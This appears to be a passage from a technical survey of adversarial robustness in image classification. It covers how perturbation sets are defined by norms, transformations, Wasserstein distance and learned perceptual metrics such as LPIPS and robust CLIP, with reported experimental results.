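In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most members of a class lie close to its border. Suppose a classifier labels black-and-white pictures of 28 × 28 pixels by whether more than half of their 784 pixels are white. A random picture has 392 white pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14. About 95% of all pictures have between 364 and 420 white pixels, so changing about 30 pixels is enough to reverse their label. Dai and Gifford use this kind of classifier to show that no general limit on robustness could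 be stricter by more than a constant factor as images get larger.

The theorem is of little use for L∞ because its limit approaches 1 as p grows. A change of 1 is the full range from black to white, so of course it can alter a label. The theorem also gives all possible images equal weight. Clean photographs are a tiny minority of the images that people could recognise as a bird, so all of them could fall in the 1% that the theorem doesn't cover.

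Dai and Gifford apply the theorem to people by imagining someone who labels images on a screen and may leave some unlabelled. Most possible images look like static, so the labelled ones make up less than half of the total and form an interesting class. The theorem then implies that a small change could turn almost any labelled image into one the person would leave unlabelled. They compare this with line drawings, where changing a few pixels can add a parachute, and conclude that a vision system that agrees with people should not be robust to every small change. However, their argument is about images that lose their label, which Tramèr and colleagues do not count as invariance adversarial examples.

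### Chains of harmless changes

A similarity rule that is right about nearly every individual change still fails if we apply it to every input. Suppose we require a classifier to give each image the same label as all of its crops. A photograph of a bird and a photograph of an aeroplane may contain the same patch of plain blue sky. Both photographs must then have the same label as the patch, so the classifier has to give the bird and the aeroplane the same label.

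Norm balls lead to the same result, since 32 steps of at most 8/255 can turn any CIFAR-10 image into any other. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves in general that only a trivial classifier can be robust at every input.

In text, a chain of near-synonyms can end in an opposite. *Websterian Synonym Chains* (Eckler, 1988) reports one that the word-puzzle writer Dmitri Borgmann published in 1967: ugly, offensive, insulting, insolent, proud, lordly, stately, grand, gorgeous, beautiful. Nine substitutions would turn "an ugly film" into "a beautiful film". Borgmann did not name his dictionaries, but Eckler checked another of his chains, from "black" to "white", and found that it needs two editions of Webster's dictionary because neither contains every step. Stricter word lists can therefore break some chains. The flaw in TextFooler let texts drift away from the original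 through the same kind of chain.

These chains work because having the same label is transitive and similarity is not. If a and b are similar and have the same label, and the same is true of b and c, then a and c have the same label but may be quite different.

Researchers therefore usually require robustness only around chosen inputs, such as the images in a test set. The sky patch may then count as a changed version of the bird photograph, but it does not become a new starting point, so the chain stops. However, if the test set contains both photographs and the patch belongs to both perturbation sets, no classifier can be fully robust on both. Full robustness requires that the perturbation sets of test inputs with different labels do not overlap. For norm balls, this means the inputs must be more than 2ε apart.

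Another solution lets the classifier decline to answer. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra label for inputs whose robustness the network cannot guarantee, and inputs with this label separate the regions with ordinary labels. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) instead requires robustness only at inputs where the classifier's score for its chosen class exceeds every other score by a set margin. Both methods extend the robustness requirement beyond a fixed list of test inputs without forcing every input to have the same label.

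### Similarity that depends on direction

Psychologists questioned whether similarity is a distance long before adversarial examples were studied. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) gives an example in which similarity is not transitive: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He also challenges the assumption that similarity is symmetric, as distance under any norm must be.

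In one experiment, 69 students chose between two phrases for each of 21 pairs of countries. For one pair, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only 3 preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated how similar the first country in each pair was to the second, with the order reversed between groups. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. The effect also appeared when people had to detect differences between briefly shown letters. They mistook one letter for another 17.1% of the time when the letter they were judging was contained in the standard, as F is in E, and 12.4% when it contained the standard.

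Tversky explains this by treating objects as sets of features. If A and B are the features of objects a and b, and f measures how prominent a set of features is, then the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The first term counts what the two have in common, and the others subtract what only one of them has. When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose each stroke of a letter counts as 1, θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. F and E share three strokes, and E has one more. The similarity of F to E is then 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4.

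A crop is part of its original, much as the letter F is part of the letter E, so an asymmetric measure can treat cropping a photograph differently from adding the missing part back. Tversky accepts that symmetry is often a good approximation, and his experiments concern judgements of similarity rather than whether two images should have the same label. The result of Tramèr and colleagues also holds for an asymmetric measure like Tversky's, because their proof only compares distances measured from the same input.

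## Defining similarity by a list of allowed image changes

Instead of using a distance, we can define a perturbation set by listing the image changes that should not affect classification, such as small rotations, shifts, crops and changes of colour. We then require a classifier to give the right answer under all of them.

### Transformations and ranges

Let T(x, θ) be the image we get by applying a transformation T to x with the setting θ. For a rotation, θ is an angle, and for a shift it is a pair of distances. If Θ is the range of allowed settings, the perturbation set is

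S(x) = {T(x, θ) : θ in Θ}

The earlier four-pixel picture shows the advantage of listing the allowed changes. No L2 ball could include the harmless change, which added 0.2 to every pixel, and exclude the harmful one. The transformation T(x, θ) = x + θ(1, 1, 1, 1), with θ between −0.2 and 0.2, can produce the harmless change but not the harmful one.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) splits the definition of an adversarial input into three conditions. The altered input must belong to a set of admissible inputs, it must be close enough to the original, and the model's behaviour must change in the way the attacker wants. With a norm ball, the second condition provides nearly all the restriction on the altered image, because the first admits any picture with valid pixel values. If we instead define similarity by a list of transformations,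 the first condition admits only images that those transformations can produce, and we can drop the second.

Crops fit this scheme well. If a photograph has 256 × 256 pixels and the window has 224 × 224, the window's top left corner can be in any of 33 rows and 33 columns. That makes 33 × 33 = 1,089 crops, and a program can run the classifier on every one. The result is the exact robust accuracy, with no attack that might miss something. If we allow every square window from 214 to 224 pixels wide, and resize the smaller ones, the number of crops rises to

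33² + 34² + … + 43² = 15,994

which is still manageable. The set also respects the asymmetry of cropping, because no crop's own set contains the full photograph.

If we allow even slight pixel noise, we can no longer check every allowed image, so we again need an attack or a certificate. If each of the 150,528 colour values in a crop may stay the same or move up or down by 1/255, every crop has 3^150,528 versions, or about 10^71,820.

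### Searching rotations and shifts

The rotated dog and horse that Sharif and colleagues used came from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet photographs of 299 × 299. They looked for harmful settings in three ways:

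- Grid search tries 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, which makes 775 versions of each image.
- "Worst of 10" tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst.
- Gradient search starts from a random setting and repeatedly adjusts the angle and shifts in the direction that makes the model's answer worse, as projected gradient descent does with pixels.

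| Accuracy of a standard model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On both photograph datasets, 200 steps of gradient search did about as much damage as a single random setting. This is surprising because gradient search is the standard method for norm balls. Engstrom and colleagues explain it by plotting the model's loss against the angle and shift. The loss has many peaks, most of them low, and gradient search climbs the nearest one and stops. Earlier experiments in pixel space had found that gradient search reached about equally high peaks from different starting points, so it mattered little which one it found.

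Grid search avoids this problem, but it can be thorough only because there are just three numbers to vary. Even then it leaves gaps, since its angles are 2° apart and its ImageNet shifts are 12 pixels apart. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared the 775 settings with a finer grid of 7,500 and found that accuracy was only slightly lower on the finer grid. The true robust accuracy could still be lower, because a network's prediction sometimes changes when a window moves by one pixel.

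Rotating or shifting a picture pushes some of it out of the frame, so missing content could cause part of the drop in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and training new models on these pictures. A grid search over rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet.

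Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised accuracy under grid search to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet, where accuracy on unaltered photographs also fell by ten percentage points. Training on the worst of ten random settings raised the ImageNet figure to 52.8% without any loss on unaltered photographs, but took about six times as long. Classifying several randomly altered copies of each input and returning the most frequent label raised accuracy further. The two methods together reached 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

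### Charging for movement

A list of transformations covers only the changes that somebody thought of. Wasserstein distance is an attempt to cover shifts, rotations and distortions all at once. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, treat the brightness of an image as a quantity of material spread over its pixels, scaled so that the total is 1. The distance between two images is the least work needed to rearrange one into the other:

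d(x, y) = min over Π of Σ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. This is a form of the earth mover's distance that depends on where pixels are, unlike the version Sen and colleagues tested.

The pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, shows why a shift is a small change by Wasserstein distance. By L2 distance, two windows of the pattern one pixel apart are as different as two images can be. Their Wasserstein distance is only 1, because all the white has to move by one pixel. The largest possible Wasserstein distance between images of 224 × 224 pixels is about 315, reached by moving everything from one corner to the opposite one. For stripes 16 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift also gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, although the L2 distance is much smaller than for the one-pixel stripes.

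An image shifted by a small Wasserstein distance can still fall outside the allowed ball. Wong and colleagues reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 94.7% to 3% within a radius of 0.1, which is enough to move 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel. The shifted stripes are at a distance of 1, ten times that radius. Shifting an ordinary photograph can produce a smaller distance, since moving a uniform area changes nothing, but a ball of this size still excludes many slight shifts.

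A larger ball would also admit harmful changes. In a handwritten digit, moving a twentieth of the ink by two pixels produces a distance of only 0.1, and that might be enough to open or close a loop. Crops also remain hard to handle. If a crop removes a bright wall, the rest of the picture makes up a larger share of the total brightness, and the wall's brightness has to move a long way.

Searching a Wasserstein ball is harder than searching a norm ball, because moving a point back into it means solving an optimisation problem. Wong and colleagues used a fast approximation. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) found in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that this approximation pulled points in too far. Points that should have landed at distance 0.5 landed between 0.27 and 0.44, so the attack searched only part of the ball. Their exact method reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 3.4%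 at a radius of 0.005, compared with 65.6% under the earlier attack. The 76% accuracy that Wong and colleagues reported at radius 0.1 after adversarial training is therefore probably too high.

### Guarantees for a range of settings

Rotation angles are continuous, so no finite list of angles proves that a classifier is right for all of them. One kind of certificate works out limits on every pixel's value. As the setting changes, each pixel follows a curve. In an example from Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, a single pixel in a picture of a traffic sign goes from black to white to grey as the camera turns by 10°. The method encloses each such curve between two straight lines:

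1. It computes the pixel's value at a few sample angles and fits a line that lies below all of them.
2. It works out how fast the gap between curve and line can change. Suppose this is at most 0.4 per degree and the samples are 0.1° apart. No angle is then more than 0.05° from a sample, so the curve can dip at most 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 below the line.
3. It lowers the line by that amount, which makes it a valid lower limit for every angle in the range, and finds an upper limit in the same way.

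A verification program then calculates which scores the network could give to any image between the limits. If the right label always scores highest, the guarantee is certain rather than statistical. If it doesn't, the classifier may still be robust, because the limits also admit images that are not rotations of the original. Splitting the range of rotations into smaller pieces excludes some of these extra images.

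The main obstacle has been computing time. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) reformulated an older program, DeepG, to run on graphics processors. They tested both programs on 100 CIFAR-10 images, 74% of which the network labelled correctly without rotation. Both certified 65% of the images for rotations of up to 10°, but DeepG took about 2,390 seconds per image and the new version took 7.6. For handwritten digits rotated by up to 30°, the certified share rose from 86% to 98% when the researchers divided the range into steps of 1° instead of 6°.

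The other kind of certificate extends randomised smoothing from pixel noise to random settings of an image change, such as the distance of a shift. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) shift an image many times by random distances, classify each copy, and return the most frequent label. This works because two successive shifts equal a single shift. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is again σΦ⁻¹(p), measured in pixels of movement. For σ = 10 and p = 0.9, no shift shorter than about 12.8 pixels can change the label.

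Rotation needs an extra step because rotated pixels rarely land exactly on the grid. A program has to blend neighbouring values, so two rotations of 15° give a slightly different picture from one of 30°. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and use ordinary pixel noise to certify an L2 ball around each copy. They then prove that every angle in between produces an image inside one of these balls. Norm balls are useful here because they only have to cover the tiny gaps between neighbouring angles and don't have to describe similarity.

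| Change | Dataset | Certified by limits on pixels | Certified by smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 10° | CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Rotation up to 5° | TinyImageNet | 18.0% | – |
| Rotation up to 30° | ImageNet | – | 30.4% |
| Change of size up to 30% | ImageNet | – | 26.4% |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | ImageNet | – | 50.0% |

The two columns come from different networks and test images, so they do not show which method is better. The smoothing figures hold with 99.9% confidence for each image. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the network used on it had no training against rotations.

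Durand and colleagues recently extended the first method to more realistic changes by certifying classifiers against camera movements, which alter perspective as well as position. Their formulas assume a flat subject, such as a traffic sign or a runway, because moving past a solid object reveals parts of it that the original photograph doesn't show. The subject doesn't have to be flat if the camera only turns on the spot. Durand and colleagues found systematic weaknesses in networks from a standard verification benchmark.

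The first method works poorly for Wasserstein balls. Wong and colleagues point out that even a small ball lets an attacker move all the brightness out of any one pixel, or fill it from its neighbours. Each pixel's own limits then span its full range of possible values, so they barely restrict the image.

### Covering several kinds of change

An attacker may be able to choose between several kinds of change, which gives a union of perturbation sets, or to apply several in a row, which gives a composition. With 1,089 crops and 31 angles, the union contains 1,089 + 31 = 1,120 images and the composition contains 1,089 × 31 = 33,759.

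Robust accuracy on a union of sets of allowed changes can't be higher than on any one of those sets. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, the standard ImageNet model was 60.4% accurate when grid search used only shifts, 45.0% when it used only rotations, and 31.4% when it combined them. If all three searches tried the same shifts and angles, accuracy on the union, which allows a shift or a rotation but not both, must lie between 31.4% and 45.0%. Any further drop to 31.4% comes from images that the model misclassifies only when they are both shifted and rotated.

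A composition of allowed changes can produce images that none of the changes can produce alone. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* for pixel noise and a small distortion that moves each pixel slightly, if the image has areas of both low and high contrast. Noise can alter a plain wall, but the distortion can't, because every pixel there has neighbours of the same colour. At the edge of a dark object, the distortion can change a pixel from black to white, which small noise can't do. Applying both can alter the wall and the edge in the same image.

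Covering more kinds of change reduces the share of images that can be certified. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues certified 51.6% of images against blurring, 50.0% against shifts of up to 100 pixels, and 61.4% against changes of up to 40% in brightness and contrast. Against all of these together, they certified only 32.8%, even though they reduced the blur, limited shifts to 10 pixels and halved the range for brightness and contrast.

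A set that fails the sufficiency test of Sharif and colleagues still fails it after we add more images. Suppose we allow an image if it is in an L∞ ball or is one of the listed crops. This is closer to a necessary condition than the ball alone, because it includes harmless crops that the ball leaves out. But if the ball contains an image that people would label differently, the larger set contains it too. Requiring both conditions would exclude that image if it is not a crop, but would also exclude almost every crop.

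### Learning the set from data

Some harmless changes are hard to write as a formula, such as the difference between a street at noon and the same street at dusk. One option is to train a generative model on pairs of images of the same scene. Given an image x and a short list of numbers z, the model produces an altered version g(x, z), and the perturbation set consists of all g(x, z) with ‖z‖ ≤ ε. This is a norm ball again, but the norm now measures the change in lighting instead of pixels. The set can be only as good as the image pairs and the model, and someone still has to choose ε.

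Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) use neither the pairs nor the generative model in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*. For each image, they find the 500 nearest training images and calculate the directions in which these images vary most. They then apply randomised smoothing with noise that is strong in those directions and weak or absent in others. The certified set is a stretched ball. If its radius is 0.64 before stretching, and the neighbours have a standard deviation of 0.3 in one direction and 0.01 in another, the set extends 0.19 in the first direction and 0.0064 in the second.

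For a network that classified photographs of faces as smiling or not smiling, this method certified 92% of test images at a noise setting of 0.5, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. The figures aren't directly comparable, because ordinary smoothing covers every direction and this method covers at most 500. The method also picks neighbours by L2 distance, which is unreliable for shifted or cropped images, and ignores their labels. A smiling face may therefore have neighbours that aren't smiling, and the certified set may then extend towards images with a different correct label.

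### Choosing the list and the ranges

Unlike any norm ball, a list of transformations can include every crop window we want to allow, exclude everything else, and often let us check the whole set. But we still have to decide which windows to allow. Engstrom and colleagues used their own judgement to set the limits of 30° and 10%, keeping the ranges small so that altered pictures would still look like the originals. Rotation needs some limit, because a handwritten 6 turned by 180° becomes a 9.

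The list also has to specify details that seem unimportant. When a program shifts an image, it can fill the gap with black pixels or a mirror image of the edge. Engstrom and colleagues found that models trained with one kind of filling were significantly less accurate when tested with the other. The ImageNet certificate for shifts of up to 100 pixels assumes mirrored edges and covers only the central 224 × 224 crop of each image.

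The most serious difficulty is that the same range of changes can be safe for one image and harmful for another. A sideways shift of 100 pixels pushes almost half of a 224-pixel-wide picture out of the frame, including any object near that edge. Even the small set of 1,089 crops can remove an object. If a bird sits within the top 20 rows of a 256 × 256 photograph, every window that starts at row 20 or below, counting from 0, misses it. There are 13 such starting rows and 33 starting columns, so 429 of the 1,089 crops contain no bird. A classifier that finds no bird in them would still be counted as wrong under robust error.

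We could let the range of allowed crops depend on the image. If someone draws a box around the bird, a program can keep only the crops that contain the whole box. But the box depends on the task as well as the photograph. If the classifier has to recognise the feeder below the bird instead, someone has to draw a new box, which changes the set of allowed crops.

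## Measuring image similarity with a neural network

A list of allowed changes applies the same ranges to every photograph unless someone adjusts them by hand. A similarity score computed from the original and changed images could account for their content automatically. Early scores of this kind used a fixed formula, while most recent ones use a neural network.

### Structural similarity

Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares small patches at the same position in two images and averages the results. For patches x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, the score is

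SSIM = [2μ_x μ_y / (μ_x² + μ_y²)] × [2σ_xy / (σ_x² + σ_y²)]

apart from small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical patches score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1.

SSIM correctly gives the earlier four-pixel picture a higher similarity score after the harmless change than after the harmful one, even though the harmless change is larger by L2 distance. If we treat (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4) as a single patch, the harmless change, which adds 0.2 to every pixel, affects only the first factor and gives a score of 0.94. The harmful change, which makes the left half brighter, keeps the mean the same but lowers the second factor, so the score is 0.71.

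On real pictures, however, Sharif and colleagues found scores in the wrong order.

| Pair of pictures | SSIM |
|---|---|
| A picture and an edited version with two actors' faces swapped | 0.95 |
| Two different animals | 0.89 |
| One of those animals, with and without added noise | 0.77 |
| The horse from the earlier example and its slightly transformed version | 0.36 |

Any threshold low enough to accept the transformed horse also accepts a different animal. SSIM still compares images position by position, so a small rotation lowers the score a lot, while replacing one face with another in the same place barely changes it. Sharif and colleagues' few hand-picked examples are enough to show that a high SSIM score is neither necessary nor sufficient for similarity.

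### Comparing activations

When an image passes through a convolutional network, each layer produces activations, which are numbers showing how strongly its feature detectors respond at each position. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) found that differences between activations match human judgements of similarity much better than SSIM does. This was true for several kinds of network, including some trained without labels. The resulting measure is called Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

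1. Run both images through the same network and record the activations of several layers. At each position in a layer, the responses of all the detectors form a vector.
2. Divide each of these vectors by its length, so that it has length 1.
3. Divide all the values in a layer by √(wh), where w and h are the layer's width and height in positions. This stops layers with many positions from dominating the result.
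4. Join all the values into one long vector φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance between the vectors for the two images: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Suppose a network has one layer with two positions and two detectors. The first image produces the activations (3, 4) and (1, 0), and the second produces (6, 8) and (0, 1). At the first position, step 2 turns both vectors into (0.6, 0.8), so doubling the activations doesn't change the distance. At the second position, the vectors differ by (1, −1), which has length √2. Dividing by the square root of the number of positions, also √2, gives a distance of 1.

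The original LPIPS also gives each detector a weight learned from human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because the measure works well without them.

For the BAPPS dataset, people saw an image patch and two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) selected 12,227 cases where all five raters made the same choice. L2 distance matched the raters' choice in 79.7% of these cases, SSIM in 80.8% and LPIPS in 92.4%.

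### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS to define a perturbation set, which they call the neural perceptual threat model:

S(x) = {x′ : ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε}

The allowed changes form a ball in the network's activation space instead of in pixel space. This ball is meant to approximate the set of all changes that people cannot notice.

The set is harder to search than an ordinary norm ball, because there is no simple way to move an image back inside it. One of their attacks, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), avoids this problem by looking for an image x′ that maximises

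loss(x′) − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The loss is high when the classifier gives a wrong answer. The second term is zero inside the set and grows as x′ moves away from it. The program tries different values of λ until it finds an adversarial image within the limit.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images found by a faster version of this attack that sometimes slightly exceeds the limit. One variant measures distance using activations from a separate network, AlexNet. The other uses the classifier's own activations, so S(x) changes as the classifier learns. For testing, Laidlaw and colleagues always measured distance with AlexNet, so the limit didn't depend on the classifier being tested.

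They trained classifiers on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth ImageNet category, and tested them against five attacks. Two were ordinary L∞ and L2 attacks. The others altered the image's JPEG compression data, moved pixels slightly (StAdv) or changed colours (ReColorAdv). The "all five" row gives the share of images that a classifier classified correctly under all five attacks.

| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | L∞ training | L2 training | PAT, own activations | PAT, AlexNet |
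|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 75.7% |
| L∞ attack | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 46.8% |
| L2 attack | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% | 41.0% |
| JPEG attack | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% | 55.9% |
| StAdv | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% | 39.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% | 40.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
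| LPA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 1.6% |

PAT gives the best result against the five attacks together, although it trains on none of them. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by measuring the altered images. Attacks that people find about equally visible produce similar LPIPS distances but very different L2 and L∞ distances. An L2 ball that covered them all would be too large for training to work well.

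On CIFAR-10, they also compared PAT with training on several attacks at once. The best such method withstood all the attacks it had trained on for 21.4% of images, while PAT with AlexNet withstood them for 27.8%. PAT took a quarter of the time, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the other method. Against L∞ attacks, PAT's accuracy was 28.7%, while a classifier trained specifically on them reached 49.0%.

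The last row of the ImageNet-100 table shows that LPA, which searches the kind of set that PAT trains on, reduces the best classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. The 32.5% figure therefore measures robustness to five particular attacks, not to every change with a small LPIPS distance. The comparison also covers only defences available in 2020, so it does not show that PAT is still the best defence against unforeseen attacks.

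### Checking LPIPS against people

Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS with an online study of 2,800 image pairs and collected about 14,000 answers. Participants saw two pictures for a second each, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between, and then said whether the pictures were the same. One picture was a photograph and the other was an attacked version of it. The study covered the five attacks and two LPIPS-based ones, each at three strengths. Participants called identical pictures different only 4.1% of the time.

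The average LPIPS distance for an attack correlated strongly with how often people noticed it (0.94, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Distances computed with an untrained network also fitted people's answers better than L2 distance did.

However, the correlation compares averages for groups of images. LPIPS could rank the groups correctly and still be wrong about many individual pairs, and defining a perturbation set requires a decision about each pair. This may partly explain why Sen and colleagues, who compared individual changes to the same photograph, found that distances between network embeddings matched people's responses poorly. Both their experiment and the study by Laidlaw and colleagues tested what people notice rather than how they label the image.

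### Fooling the measure

LPIPS uses a neural network to define the changes that a neural network should withstand. In a passage that Sharif and colleagues quote, Goodfellow and colleagues had already called adversarial examples "particularly disappointing" because researchers often used distances between network features to approximate perceptual distance. An attack on LPIPS can make it assign a large distance to an invisible change, so that S(x) wrongly excludes the altered image, or a small distance to two very different images, so that S(x) wrongly includes one.

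Most of the evidence concerns the first kind. Ghildyal and Liu took the cases where a measure agreed with all the human raters and slightly altered the distorted patch judged closer to the original. They counted how often this reversed the measure's ranking. The table gives results for pixel changes of at most about 4/255 and for changes to a single pixel.

| Measure | Rankings reversed, small changes to many pixels | Rankings reversed, one pixel |
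|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 21% | 67% |

Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were hard to see. DISTS, which is also based on a neural network and agrees with people almost as often as LPIPS does, shows that using a network does not always make a measure more fragile than L2 distance. But none of the measures they tested withstood every attack. Changes designed to attack LPIPS also reversed some rankings by every other measure, so an attacker doesn't need access to the measure in use.

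Reversing a ranking might require only a small change in distance, but the distances can also change greatly. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) changed each pixel by at most 0.05 and pushed the LPIPS distance above 0.5 for nearly all the ImageNet-100 test photographs. They treat 0.5 as the point where people can see a difference. A perturbation set with that limit would exclude these altered photographs, although they look almost the same as the originals.

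The second kind of error is worse for a definition of robustness because it can put images with a different label into S(x). *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann et al., 2025) demonstrates this error with CLIP, which embeds both images and text. The researchers started from a plain grey picture and adjusted its pixels until its embedding closely matched that of a photograph. The result looked like noise. If cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings defined S(x), a robust classifier would have to give the noise the same label as the photograph.

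### More robust measures

R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. Ghazanfari and colleagues relearned the detector weights from the BAPPS judgements, but at each step altered one of the distorted patches to make the measure's answer as wrong as possible. On distortions produced by neural networks, the original LPIPS scored 83.5% agreement with people without an attack and 70.0% under an attack at L∞ radius 8/255. R-LPIPS scored 83.0% without an attack and 75.2% under the same kind of attack.

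R-LPIPS can also be used to limit attacks on the CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with PAT. The AlexNet version kept 9.8% accuracy under LPA with an LPIPS limit of 0.5, but only 0.2% with an R-LPIPS limit of 0.5. This does not necessarily show that R-LPIPS defines a better set of allowed images. R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances than LPIPS to images that fool LPIPS, so the same limit may allow larger changes.

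*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) offers a proof. It builds on DreamSim, which Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) trained on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgements. DreamSim joins each image's embeddings from three large vision models, and the distance between two images is one minus the cosine similarity of their joined embeddings. *LipSim* found that DreamSim is easy to fool. Changes with an L2 norm of only 1 moved 500 ImageNet photographs an average DreamSim distance of about 0.6 from their originals, a distance the paper also found between clearly different pictures.

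They therefore trained a new network f to imitate DreamSim, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and embeddings of length 1. Since the cosine similarity of such embeddings is their inner product, a change δ to an image x₁ alters its distance to another image x₂ by

|⟨f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁), f(x₂)⟩| ≤ ‖f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The first inequality holds because f(x₂) has length 1, and the second because of the Lipschitz limit. The distance therefore cannot change by more than the L2 norm of the pixel change.

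On NIGHTS, one version of LipSim agreed with people in 82.9% of cases. The proof guaranteed a correct answer for 66.4% of cases at L2 radius 36/255, or about 0.14, and for 23.5% at about 0.42. Both radii are tiny, and the general inequality gives no useful bound for large pixel changes, since one minus a cosine similarity always lies between 0 and 2. The one-pixel shift of the striped picture, which moves it by an L2 distance of 97, could therefore still produce any LipSim distance.

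Croce and colleagues instead adversarially trained CLIP's image encoder so that a photograph altered within L∞ radius 4/255 kept nearly the same embedding as the original. This made the encoder more robust and improved its agreement with people on unaltered images. The next table gives their results for several measures, some fine-tuned on the NIGHTS judgements. The attacks altered the reference image within L∞ radius 4/255 or L2 radius 3.

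| Measure | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, L∞ | NIGHTS, L2 | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim, most robust version | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Robust CLIP, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

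Guessing would score about 50%, so a score near zero means the attack can reverse almost any choice. R-LPIPS does far worse here than in its original test, although the radius is only half as large. Croce and colleagues altered the reference image instead of a distorted one, and probably also used a stronger attack. Even robust CLIP does badly on BAPPS under attack. The two distorted patches in BAPPS are often hard to rank, so a small change may reverse their order.

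Robustness matters when a similarity measure is used as a filter. Croce and colleagues built a detector for pornographic images that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in a small labelled collection. With ordinary CLIP, an attack at 8/255 reduced the share of such images the detector caught from 91.6% to 4.2%. With robust CLIP, the share fell from 92.2% to 75.0%.

When they repeated the grey-picture experiment with robust CLIP, the result resembled the original photograph. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) use this property to explain classifiers' decisions. They search for a small, meaningful change that would give an image a different label. Such searches often end in adversarial examples when change is measured with pixel distances or ordinary network features, so Zaher and colleagues use the activations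 of a robust network instead.

All these repairs rely on norm balls again. R-LPIPS and robust CLIP train on changes within an L∞ ball, and LipSim's guarantee covers an L2 ball. If the ball is small enough to contain only harmless changes, these methods make the measure more reliable without causing new errors. But none of them directly protects the measure against attacks that use shifts, crops or other large pixel changes.

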